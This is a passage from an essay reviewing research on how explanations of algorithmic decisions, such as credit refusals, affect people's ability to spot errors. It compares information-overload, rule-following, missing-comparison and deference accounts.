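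The message gave people two more sentences to read, and the formula stayed on the screen. If people had been missing the error because there was too much information in front of them, the message should have made them slightly less likely to notice it. Instead, the average estimate for the 726-square-foot apartment fell by $160,000 among people who saw the formula. Once they were told about the strange layout, they could evidently deal with it and the formula together. This is more evidence against the explanation that their working memory was full, and it fits the idea that they had been looking in the wrong place.

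The second sentence of the message makes this harder to interpret. A participant may have noticed the three bathrooms but assumed that the formula deals with them properly. When the researchers ask her to take the layout into account, she may conclude that the formula doesn't, and lower her estimate. The message would then work because she felt free to overrule the model, not because it overcame a distraction. Showing some people only the first sentence would have helped to separate these possibilities, as would asking people afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had.

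The researchers acknowledge that they recorded nothing about how people reached their answers. They use "overload" to mean a crowded display that affects what people attend to, not a strain on working memory. This is narrower than "information overload" suggests, and it is the version their results support best.

They propose that a second model could flag unusual cases automatically. A lender could try this with applicants like Ana, but the model would have to detect that her case was unusual. If it could do that reliably, the lender might do better to send her application to a member of staff before refusing it.

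### Older research on information overload

The idea that people can have too much information is much older than explanations of algorithms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a 1967 article by the management theorist Russell Ackoff, who argued that managers suffered more from an excess of irrelevant information than from a lack of relevant information.

In 1974, Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn tested a similar idea on shoppers. They asked people to choose a laundry detergent and varied the number of brands and the number of facts about each one. A choice counted as correct if it matched the person's stated preferences. The researchers reported that people with more information made worse choices but felt more satisfied with them and more certain about them.

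J. Edward Russo and other critics quickly objected that the result combined two kinds of information, the number of brands and the number of facts about each. Someone who picks at random has a one in four chance of finding the best of four brands, but only a one in twelve chance with twelve, so accuracy will tend to fall as brands are added even if nobody is overloaded. Russo reanalysed the data and argued that, for a given number of brands, more facts about each one had helped. A credit notice concerns one decision, and what varies is the number of facts about it, so it resembles the part of the experiment in which Russo found that more information was better.

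Later work gave overload a smaller role. Naresh Malhotra reported in 1982 that choices did get worse when people had to consider 15 or more attributes, which is a lot for a notice to an individual. Jacoby himself concluded in 1984 that consumers could be overloaded but generally would not be, because they stop reading before that point. A 2004 review by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis describes the usual picture as an upside-down U, in which decisions improve with more information up to some point and then get worse. This curve is hard to test without knowing where the peak is, because a researcher can explain almost any result by saying that people were on one side or the other.

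Even a small amount of extra information can make decisions worse. *Having too much information can lead us to make worse decisions* (Reynolds, 2020) describes experiments by Min Zheng and colleagues, who asked 1,718 people what a student should do to avoid gaining weight while still having fun with her friends. Of those who got no further information, 88.8% chose the right answer, a healthy diet. The share fell to 82.7% among those given a short text on how diet and exercise affect weight, and to 80.1% among those given a simple diagram.

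In a second experiment, on managing type 2 diabetes, a diagram helped people who didn't have the condition but cut accuracy to 50% among people who did. The researchers suggest that the diagram made them doubt what they already knew. Neither limited checking nor full working memory explains this well, because a simple diagram should be no harder to read for someone who has diabetes. The parallel with credit is imperfect, but applicants are also experts on their own circumstances, and an explanation could make them doubt a correct judgment.

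### Studies that measured mental load

The apartment experiments inferred overload from people's answers. Other researchers have asked people directly how hard they found a task. *Incremental XAI* (2024) explains that studies often judge how demanding an explanation is by the number of attributes in it or the complexity of its charts, and that the most common remedy is to show fewer attributes. But a shorter explanation can't express as much.

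Recent studies mostly don't find that people report more effort when they receive an explanation, which is evidence against the claim that explanations generally overload people. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment on Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next when each trial is expensive. Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire with six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Explanations did not significantly raise the overall score in any format, and they lowered mental demand. People given explanations as rules also reported less effort and frustration. The experiment compared each person's ratings with explanations to their own baseline ratings, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

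*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) found that the type of explanation had no significant effect on how much mental effort people reported, but that people reported more effort, and took longer, when the AI's answer was wrong. This makes it harder to use reported effort as evidence that mental load causes people to miss errors. Some participants may have found the wrong answers harder because they sensed a mistake, in which case high effort would be a sign of detection rather than a cause of missed errors.

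Low effort doesn't guarantee good judgment either. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants reported lower mental load when the AI expressed high confidence, and their odds of relying on it were about 3.4 times as high. One natural reading is that people find it easy to agree with a confident AI because they check it less.

Some evidence suggests that too much detail is tiring. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) examined breast cancer care tools that ranged from giving no explanation to giving increasingly detailed ones. It concludes that overly detailed explanations can demand extra mental effort, while concise, relevant ones have the most potential to reduce it. It also cites an earlier study that found no significant difference in mental load between people who received explanations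 and those who saw only the AI's output.

These results are mainly evidence against the explanation that working memory fills up, since people should notice that strain. Limited checking and distraction could cause people to miss errors without their feeling any strain. A reader who stops after 12 entries has done no more work than usual, and one who is absorbed in a formula may find the task pleasant. To test these two explanations, researchers would need to know what people looked at, which a questionnaire about effort doesn't measure.

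### What the load account predicts for each error

If too much information hides errors, fewer people should find an input error as the number of true entries around it grows, unless the false entry is one that everybody checks. People should find input errors most often in a notice that lists only the facts the lender used. Adding the decision rule should reduce detection about as much as adding any other line that takes the same time to read.

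Application errors are different because people can't find them without knowing the rule. Stating a short rule should therefore increase correct challenges, even though it makes the notice longer. The benefit should shrink as the rule gains more conditions, because Ana would have to check each condition against her own data to find the one the system got wrong.

To spot a rule error, Ana needs the facts that the rule ignores. A longer notice can help if the extra lines contain those facts, but should make the error harder to spot if they don't. The versions of the load account differ on how much harm a one-line rule should do. Under limited checking, the harm should be slight, as with the thirteenth entry in the earlier sketch. Under distraction, a single line could do much more harm, but an equally prominent line about something irrelevant should then do similar harm, because the effect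 doesn't depend on the line's information about the lender's reasoning.

The load account also implies that crowding a notice should reduce correct challenges but leave false alarms roughly unchanged. A reader who fails to find an error in a crowded notice will usually accept the decision, but the crowding gives her no new reason to trust the lender. The same pattern appeared among the invented readers who were worse at telling wrong decisions from right ones.

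## The case that stating the rule turns attention to whether it was followed

In the rule-following account, stating a decision rule can hide an error because it gives the reader something definite to check. Once she sees that the rule was followed, she has no obvious reason to ask whether the rule is any good. The harm therefore depends on the line's content, whereas if distraction alone explained it, any prominent line could hide an error, even a line about the lender's opening hours.

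### How a check can replace a judgment

Suppose the lender that refused Ana over the €40 phone bill shows her the file but doesn't state its rule. She wants to know why it refused her, so she has to look for a reason herself. She finds the collection account and wonders whether it could justify a refusal, given her otherwise good record. To answer that, she has to judge how risky a borrower she is, and that judgment exposes the error.

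Now suppose the lender adds its 24-month rule. Ana knows why it refused her, so she can stop searching the file. She can also check with an easy sum whether the lender followed the rule. Her answer agrees with the lender's decision, and because she worked it out herself, the agreement feels like verification. She never asks whether the lender can learn much about her from the age of one small debt.

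The FCA researchers similarly think that spelling out the logic let participants "figure out" the decision, and that participants may have relied on that logic because they would otherwise have had to weigh conflicting facts about the applicant.

In 2002, Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described a general form of this, which they called attribute substitution. They argued that people who face a hard question often answer an easier, related one without noticing the switch. Ana can answer "Does the rule cover me?" in five seconds, but "Is this a good way to decide about me?" is hard because she has no procedure for answering it and can't tell when she has finished.

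The match between rule and outcome reveals nothing about whether the rule is sound. If the system follows its rule, the two will match whether the rule is good or bad:

P(match | sound rule) = P(match | unsound rule) = 1

Suppose, for illustration, that Ana starts out giving a 5% chance to an input error, 5% to an application error, 20% to a rule error and 70% to no error. She checks the date and does the sum, and both are right. This rules out the input and application errors, leaving a rule error and no error in the ratio 20 to 70. The probability that the refusal is wrong has fallen from 30% to 22%, but the probability of a rule error has risen from 20% to 22%. She would be wrong to conclude that she had verified the decision, because she tested for only two of the three kinds of error.

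### Overlooking the question or leaving it to the lender

The FCA researchers' hypothesis combines two ideas that have different consequences. The first, the attention reading, is that people who see the logic concentrate on whether the algorithm followed it and don't consider whether it was sound. The second, the standard reading, is that people judge the decision by a different standard because they think the choice of rule is up to someone else. They may well consider whether the rule is sound, and even decide that it is crude, but they accept the decision because the lender followed the rule.

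On the standard reading, people need not have missed anything. A shopper who tries to return an unworn coat on day 31 of a 30-day returns policy may find the policy petty, but she wouldn't normally say the shop had made a mistake. Lenders set their own criteria too, and nobody is entitled to a credit card. An applicant could reasonably think that a lender must use accurate data and treat her the same as everybody else, but may otherwise be as cautious as it likes.

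People also value consistent treatment for its own sake. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) summarises work by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others on procedural justice, which covers qualities such as transparency, consistency and politeness. Tyler found that people may accept a proceeding with these qualities as fair even when they lose. A stated rule suggests that the lender treats all applicants alike, although a single notice can't prove it.

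The wording of the credit experiment may have encouraged participants to adopt this standard. In the full messages, which the FCA reproduces in its annex, participants were invited to object if they believed there was "something wrong with how the algorithm assisted us", which could easily mean a malfunction. Nobody asked them whether the applicant was likely to miss a payment, although the researchers scored their answers on that basis. Every group saw this wording, so the wording alone can't explain the differences between groups. But it may have had more influence on participants who had been given a rule, because only they could check the outcome against a rule.

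Under the attention reading, people who accept the refusal in Scenario 4 have missed an error, whereas under the standard reading, some of them saw what the researchers saw but don't consider it an error. Both groups get the same score, but a lender would need to prompt the people who hadn't thought about the rule and tell the others that they are allowed to object to the rule.

### Knowing a rule and knowing why it is the rule

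Selbst and Barocas, who write about law and technology, explain why stating a rule can't settle whether it is sound. They distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people can't understand how it reaches its results, and nonintuitive if they can understand it but can't see why the relationships it relies on should hold. A clear description of the rule solves only the first problem. The second requires an explanation of why the rule is what it is, and they argue that existing laws and technical methods mostly provide only a description.

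Ana's 24-month rule is very easy to understand, but it leaves out what she would want to know to judge whether it is justified: how often people with one small, settled debt go on to default, why the lender chose 24 months instead of 12, and whether the lender tried a version that took the size of the debt into account. Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document such choices, including the options they rejected, so that others can examine how the model was developed.

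Their article is a legal and conceptual argument, and they didn't test how people read notices. They say people usually rely on intuition to get from a description to an evaluation. The rule-following account goes further by implying that many readers never take that step. So the article supports the claim that stating a rule doesn't settle whether the rule is sound, but it can't show that readers assume it does.

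If they do, the explanation fails to do what most researchers want. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most work on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations rarely improve people's decisions because they rarely let people verify that the AI's answer is correct. A lender's rule lets people verify only whether the lender followed it.

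### How people test and enforce rules

Research on how people test hypotheses seems at first to support the account. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, people had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, knowing only that 2-4-6 fitted it. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested sets such as 8-10-12. These sets always fitted, because the actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Most participants announced at least one wrong rule.

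Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha re-examined this kind of result in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They called the participants' approach a positive test strategy, meaning that people test cases that should fit if their hypothesis is true. They argued that this is often sensible. It goes wrong in Wason's task because the true rule is broader than people's guesses, so every positive test succeeds.

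But positive testing should help Ana find the error. If her hypothesis is that people with recent collection accounts don't repay, her own case is a positive test of it. She has a recent collection account, so the hypothesis implies that she won't repay, but she has ten years of evidence that she does. She misses the error only if she is testing a different hypothesis, that the lender followed its rule. Klayman and Ha's work doesn't explain why she would choose that hypothesis, so it is weaker support than it might appear for the claim that stating the rule turns her attention to whether it was followed.

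Experiments on enforcing rules are more relevant. In another of Wason's puzzles, the selection task, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to find out whether a rule holds. Very few succeed when the rule is about letters and numbers. In a study Richard Griggs and James Cox published in 1982, people imagined being a police officer enforcing the rule that beer drinkers must be over 19, and almost three-quarters succeeded. They chose to check the beer drinker's age and the under-age person's drink.

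In 1992, Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug showed that people's choices also depend on whose side they take. One of their rules was that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. People who took the employee's side mostly looked for someone who had worked the weekend and got no day off, while those who took the employer's side mostly looked for someone who had taken the day off without working the weekend. It is well established that social rules make the task much easier, but researchers still disagree about why.

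These results suggest that Ana would be good at checking whether the lender broke its rule at her expense, for example by refusing her over a 40-month-old account. They don't show that checking for violations would stop her from evaluating the rule itself, because the experimenters told people to look for violations and never asked them whether 19 was a sensible drinking age.

In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020), Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme de Almeida asked people to judge cases in which a rule's wording and its purpose conflicted. The title refers to a puzzle in legal philosophy about whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a military truck that veterans want to put there as a memorial. Both wording and purpose affected people's judgments about whether someone had broken the rule, but wording mattered more. People gave more weight to purpose when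 the conditions encouraged quick, intuitive answers, and followed the wording more closely when the conditions encouraged analysis.

In the phone bill case, as in the truck case, the rule's wording applies but its purpose doesn't. The study suggests that many people would say the rule covers Ana, and that telling them to think carefully could make this more likely. However, participants judged whether someone had broken a rule, which is a narrower question than whether a decision was good. A person can agree that the truck breaks the ban and still think the park should allow it.

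### Examples and ingredient lists in a food experiment

Unlike the research above, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation of an AI system's output. Participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right three-quarters of the time.

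An inductive explanation showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, leaving people to draw their own conclusion. A deductive explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and people could combine this list with general knowledge about which foods are fatty. After exclusions, 102 participants remained. Of these, 65 saw explanations, one type for half of the plates and the other type for the rest, while 19 saw recommendations without explanations and 18 had no AI.

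| | Deductive (ingredients) | Inductive (similar plates) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |
| Share of people who preferred it | 63% | 37% |

The difference when the AI was wrong is statistically significant (p = 0.01), and the researchers report that repeating the experiment gave the same main results. People recognised errors less often with the explanation they liked better. They also trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients. As in the credit experiment, a designer who chose the explanation people preferred would have chosen the one that was worse for catching errors.

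The question had only two possible answers, so people who answered correctly when the AI was wrong had to disagree with it. This allows an estimate of d′, which measures how well people tell wrong recommendations from right ones. It is about 0.8 with ingredient lists and 1.1 with similar plates. People who saw ingredient lists were also slightly less likely to disagree when the AI was right (19% against 22%), though that difference could be due to chance. These are rough figures calculated from group averages, but they suggest that people who saw ingredient lists were worse at telling wrong recommendations from right ones than people who saw similar plates, and not just more willing to agree.

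The ingredient lists weren't decision rules, so this result doesn't show that examples work better than rules. The lists didn't include a threshold or state how much fat the AI attributed to each ingredient. The errors were also input errors, whereas the rule-following account is mainly about rule errors. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A reader could have found a false ingredient by looking at the photograph, and the ingredient list should have made this easier.

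Buçinca and colleagues instead suspect that people in the main experiment avoided the effort of examining the ingredient lists and went along with the AI. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer and found ingredient lists more mentally demanding than similar plates. Their accuracy was 64% with both types of explanation, so the disadvantage of ingredient lists didn't appear when people had to engage with them.

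They also asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the main task. One participant often judged the plate first and then used the recommendation to confirm that judgment. With ingredient lists, people went through the AI's reasoning before deciding. One of them considered the nuts, cream cheese and cake that the AI had recognised in a dessert, agreed that nuts and dairy are fatty, and accepted the answer. This is close to what the rule-following account describes, where someone works through the system's reasoning and agrees with each step. But these 11 people accepted wrong recommendations more often when they saw similar plates, the opposite of the main result. The researchers think that talking aloud may have made people reason more carefully than usual, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

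The experiment also doesn't show which explanation caused the difference, because the researchers don't give separate figures for how people without explanations did when the AI was wrong. Ingredient lists may have made errors harder to detect, or similar plates may have made them easier to detect.

### Later comparisons of rules, examples and counterfactuals

Later experiments don't consistently favour examples over rules. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested advice on insulin doses for people with diabetes, explaining it with either a rule or an example. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. If stating a rule did harm simply by drawing attention to whether the system had followed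 it, examples should have been safer here.

Valerie Chen and colleagues found a clearer advantage for examples when they compared them with explanations that showed how much each feature had contributed to a prediction (*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, 2023). People made better decisions with examples than with the feature explanations, which increased their reliance on wrong predictions. This resembles the drop that the credit researchers saw with their features-based explanation. Neither explanation stated a rule, though, so a list of important features may be enough to cause the problem.

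A counterfactual explanation describes how the facts would have to differ for the outcome to change. Min Hun Lee and Chong Jun Chew reported in 2023 that counterfactuals reduced reliance on wrong AI assessments of stroke patients' exercises by 21% compared with highlighting the important features. Their study had only 17 participants, seven of them therapists. A counterfactual for Ana would be that the lender would have accepted her if her account had been more than 24 months old. That gives the threshold as plainly as the rule does, so she could use it for the same check. But it might also make her wonder why waiting seven months would make her a safe borrower.

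The 2025 experiment on Bayesian optimisation compared rules with charts and ordinary text, and the format made no noticeable difference to how well participants did. They were adjusting settings to reach a goal, so they had no decision to check. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a stated rule on rule errors as cleanly as the credit experiment.

### When a stated rule exposes its own flaw

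An obvious objection to the rule-following account is that people can't criticise a rule they haven't seen, and some rules look absurd once written down. "We refuse anyone with a single collection account, however small and whatever they earn" would probably draw complaints. Stating the rule also gives Ana something specific to argue against, whereas a bare refusal leaves her guessing at the reason.

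*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, gives good evidence that stating a rule helps people catch errors. It describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One system learned the rule that having asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. But using the rule to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The team noticed the problem because it could read the rule, and it decided against using a more accurate model that it couldn't inspect.

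Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues produced a similar result on purpose in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them, so it learned to identify wolves by the snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of them trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of the images it relied on, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

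A defender of the rule-following account can accept both results. The doctors and researchers working on pneumonia were deciding whether to use the model, and Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, so both groups were judging the rule. Ana, by contrast, thinks her job is to find out what happened to her application. The two sets of findings are compatible if seeing a rule helps people who set out to evaluate it and harms people who only want to understand a decision.

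Some kinds of flaw are also easier to notice than others. The asthma rule ran in the wrong direction and snow has nothing to do with being a wolf, so anyone with some knowledge of the subject can see that something is wrong. Collection accounts really do suggest a higher risk of missed payments, and the flaw in the lender's rule is that it ignores everything else. A reader who asks whether the rule makes sense may answer yes, because for most people it does. Selbst and Barocas make a related point when they argue that people can use intuition to identify obviously good or bad rules but struggle with patterns that are "simply strange". A crude rule is difficult for the opposite reason, because it seems ordinary.

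The wording in the credit experiment didn't make the flaw easy to see, either. The rule used a threshold of 0.5 accounts and didn't mention that a high income would make no difference, so readers had to work out for themselves that one account was enough and that nothing could outweigh it. A plainer rule might have led to more challenges, so the experiment doesn't show that stating a rule always does harm.

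However, there is little sign that the rule helped people argue their case. The figures in the FCA's annex show that adding it made almost no difference to how many challengers picked the reason the researchers intended as the answer for either rule error. The answer options overlapped, but if the rule had made it clearer what to challenge, more people should have identified what was wrong.

Still, most people who saw the rule in Scenario 4 challenged the decision. Adding the rule reduced the number of challenges by only about a sixth, so the rule-following account can't describe how everyone reads a notice. Publishing a rule may also help in ways that an experiment on individual applicants can't measure. A journalist or debt adviser who reads the same rule in 50 refusal letters can look for the people it treats badly, which is much harder when each letter gives only an outcome.

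### What the rule-following account predicts

If stating a rule leads people to check whether a decision followed it, they should correctly challenge fewer errors in the rule itself, and the drop should be largest when the rule is easy to apply. With a one-condition rule, people can quickly confirm that the decision matches and feel satisfied. A rule with eight conditions, or a formula that people can't work out, should do less harm because fewer readers will manage to confirm a match. The limited-checking and working-memory versions of the load account imply the reverse, because a longer rule gives people more to read and remember.

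Application errors should become much easier to find, because a person checking whether the lender followed its rule is looking for this kind of error. Someone who applies the 24-month rule to a 40-month-old account will see that the outcome doesn't match. The benefit should be large when the rule is short. The load account also predicts a benefit here, so finding one wouldn't favour either account.

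Whether people notice an input error depends on which facts they check against the rule. If Ana applies the rule to her own history, she will find that she has no collection account and the refusal will look wrong. If she applies it to the figures in the lender's table, the false collection account will match the rule and she may miss the error. The hypothesis about attention doesn't predict which facts she will use.

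False alarms and correct challenges to rule errors should both fall. An applicant who would have disputed a sound refusal out of disappointment can also check the rule against her case, see that it covers her and drop the matter. Crowding alone should leave false alarms roughly unchanged.

Finally, people should notice more errors if they are asked to judge the rule itself. A general instruction to check the decision carefully might not help, because people could respond by checking more carefully whether the rule was followed. They would need a specific question, such as whether one collection account is a good enough reason to refuse this applicant. The apartment-price experiments offer some support for this, because the formula did less harm when people had priced each apartment beforehand or read the message about its unusual layout. In both cases, they had a reason to think about the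 apartment as well as the formula.

The two readings imply different results when people are asked whether the rule is sound. If they hadn't considered that question, asking it should increase both criticism of the rule and challenges to the decision. If they think the lender is entitled to set the rule, they may agree that it is a bad one and still accept the refusal, until the lender tells them that they can challenge the rule itself.

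## Two further accounts, missing comparisons and greater deference

According to the load and rule-following accounts, something that a fuller explanation adds makes errors harder to detect. But when the FCA researchers replaced the data-centric explanation with one of the others, they also removed facts. According to the missing-comparison account, errors became harder to detect because readers could no longer see the facts that made the decision look wrong. According to the deference account, which doesn't depend on which facts a notice contains, people become more willing to accept a decision when they get a reason for it, whether the decision is right or wrong.

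### What the other notices left out

In Scenario 4, readers of the data-centric notice could compare the applicant with past applicants on six measures. The messages in the FCA's annex show how little of this the other groups saw:

| | Applicant | Average | In the other notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection accounts | 1 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Late payments | 0 | 0.14 | No |
| Credit already paid off | 100% | 47% | No |
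| Credit limit in use | 11% | 38% | No |
| Income | £180,000 | £43,166 | No |
| Total card limit | £6,000 | £10,257 | No |

Four of the six comparisons favoured the applicant, and the other notices left out all four. Readers of the two combination notices learned that the applicant had ten times as many collection accounts as usual, but not how the applicant compared in any other way. In Scenario 5, the other notices listed four facts, three of them unfavourable, and left out an income of £280,000.

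Ana's phone bill shows why this could matter. Suppose the lender tells her only that she has one collection account and that the average applicant has 0.10. She looks like a bad risk. Now suppose it adds that her debt was €40, compared with an average collection debt of €900, and that she has made no late payments in ten years, compared with three for the average applicant. (These figures are invented.) The second notice is longer, but it makes the refusal look odd.

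Under the load account, a notice with one row should be the easiest to check, but under the missing-comparison account the single row is the problem. The rule-following account applies only if the notice gives the reader some of the lender's logic to check. A missing comparison could do harm even if the notice gave none of that logic, for instance if the lender deleted the income row from the data-centric table and changed nothing else.

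### Omissions are hard to notice

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed in 1978 how easily people overlook what a display leaves out. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch, and put "all other problems" at 7.8%.

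Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. Professional mechanics also gave that branch much too small a share. The shortened tree was easier to read than the full one and contained no rule, so neither load nor rule-following explains the mistake.

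People may have had a sensible reason for it, since someone looking at the tree could assume that whoever drew it had included the main causes. Readers of a credit notice could similarly assume that the lender has listed everything that matters, and conclude that income doesn't matter.

The gap in the credit notices was a clue that the algorithm had ignored income. But people find it hard to learn from an absence. Joseph Newman, William Wolff and Eliot Hearst reported in 1980 that adults had much more trouble working out which displays were correct when the clue was a missing symbol than when it was a symbol they could see.

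A figure can also have little effect because people have nothing to compare it with. In a 1996 study, Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the new-looking one ($24 against $20), but people who saw both offered more for the torn one ($27 against $19). Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary without seeing another one.

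This helps explain why averages might matter for some rows of the credit table. Many applicants wouldn't know whether using 11% of a credit limit is unusually low. But hardly anyone needs an average to see that £180,000 is a high income, so a comparison should matter least for income, which is the fact that stands out most.

### Everyone saw the income in the profile

One objection to this account is that every group had the income figure, because it was in the profile that everybody read before the lender's message. In the fault-tree study, by contrast, people had to think of the missing causes themselves. The account can therefore hold only in a weaker form, that readers knew the applicant's income but gave it less weight because the message didn't mention it.

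There is good evidence that people can do this. Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky (1996) gave all participants the same background facts about a legal dispute. Some then read the arguments of one side's lawyer, and others read both sides. The lawyers added nothing that a reader couldn't have worked out from the background. Even so, participants who had read one side leaned towards it when they predicted how a jury would vote, and they were less accurate and more confident than those who had read both. Asking them to rate the strength of the other side's case greatly reduced the bias.

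The features-based notice in Scenario 4 resembles a one-sided argument because it mentions only the fact against the applicant. The profile contains the information needed to defend the applicant, but readers have to put that defence together. This reading answers the objection, but it changes the account from one about what people can find out to one about what a notice emphasises. The data-centric group also saw the income twice, so the repetition may have helped as much as the comparison with the average.

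An account based on emphasis resembles the distraction version of the load account, in which the reader looks at the wrong thing, but the two imply different remedies. The lender should shrink or remove a prominent row if it distracts people, but can leave it unchanged and put the favourable facts beside it if the problem is a missing comparison.

The missing-comparison account therefore predicts that restoring the omitted facts will increase correct challenges to rule errors, even in a long notice. Adding a rule beneath an unchanged table should make no difference, because it doesn't remove any comparison. The omissions also shouldn't matter much for an input error, as long as the notice includes the false fact, or for an application error, which Ana finds by counting months.

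The effect on false alarms depends on the facts. In Scenario 2, the missing rows included an income of £21,117 and a card at 96% of its limit, so restoring them would make the refusal look more reasonable. But restoring missing rows might make an applicant with a high salary and a history of unpaid debts more inclined to dispute a sound refusal.

### Accepting a decision because it comes with reasons

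The best-known evidence for deference comes from experiments in which people make the decision themselves with advice from an AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, at roughly 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law school questions.

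Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that supported the answer. People did better with the AI than without it, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains when it was right roughly offset the losses when it was wrong.

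In an earlier experiment with a similar result, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The more information people received from the AI, the more often they accepted its answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines these results and measures reliance by how well people's decisions turned out instead of how often they agreed with the AI. By that measure, telling people how accurate the AI was helped them more than highlighting words in the review. The paper suggests that knowing the AI's accuracy helped people judge when it was likely to do better than they would.

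Measuring how often people agree with an AI can also make a change in their willingness to agree look like better judgment. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared people who received a recommendation with people who saw only the AI's explanation and had to reach their own answer. The second group followed the AI's wrong answers less often, but they also went against it in 41% of the cases in which it was right, compared with 18% for people who saw a recommendation. A researcher who tested only cases in which the AI was wrong would have concluded that withholding the recommendation improved people's judgment.

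The kind of explanation matters too. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a pilot study on peer-to-peer lending. Participants followed 62.0% of the AI's wrong recommendations when they got no explanation, 62.5% when they saw which features had mattered, and 70.9% when they saw the financial result the AI predicted for each choice. The list of features made almost no difference, which suggests that not just any explanation increases deference.

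### When checking the answer is easy

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong answers when checking them takes too much effort. Their paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), reports five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route drawn through the maze and could check whether the line ran through a wall.

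On difficult mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. A drawn route also worked better than written directions, which take longer to check. In a third study, the researchers made the AI's mistakes more obvious and people accepted even fewer wrong answers, with no sign of a minimum level of deference. That study had only 31 new participants, whom the researchers compared with people from the first two studies, so its results are suggestive at best.

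These results rule out the strongest version of the deference account, in which reasons always make people more accepting. But a person who sees the line cross a wall in a maze knows the answer is wrong. Ana's sum is just as easy to check, but it can't show her that the credit rule is unsound. Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument implies that a stated rule should help people find application errors, which an easy check can reveal, but gives no reason to expect help with rule errors.

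In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked 300 people to predict either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. A third of them worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a short if-then rule explaining it. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but the rules had no significant effect on how often they followed either.

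This result doesn't fit well with either deference or rule-following. The reason may be that participants, unlike those in the credit experiment, learned after each of the 50 cases whether their answer had been right, so they could discover how often the AI was wrong. Ana can't discover this, because she gets one refusal and no feedback.

### The newest experiments

Two studies published in 2026 found that explanations could lead people to follow wrong outputs, but neither found the simple pattern that the deference account predicts. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and a system's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as exam grades and English skills, had affected each score.

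The charts for the wrong scores contained mistakes that people could find. In one, the final grade strongly lowered the score, although the CV showed that the grade was above average. The researchers expected people who compared the chart with the CV to realise that the score was too low. Instead, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. The published correlation implies a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. For accurate scores, the charts made no significant difference.

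If the charts had made people more deferential, their ratings should also have moved closer to the accurate scores. There was room for this, since their ratings still differed from those scores by about 15 points on average. People felt that they understood the system better with the charts, but they didn't report trusting it more or finding it more competent. These results look more like a reduced ability to tell good scores from bad ones than greater deference. They need repeating, because they come from an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned as their main test and that used data from 2022.

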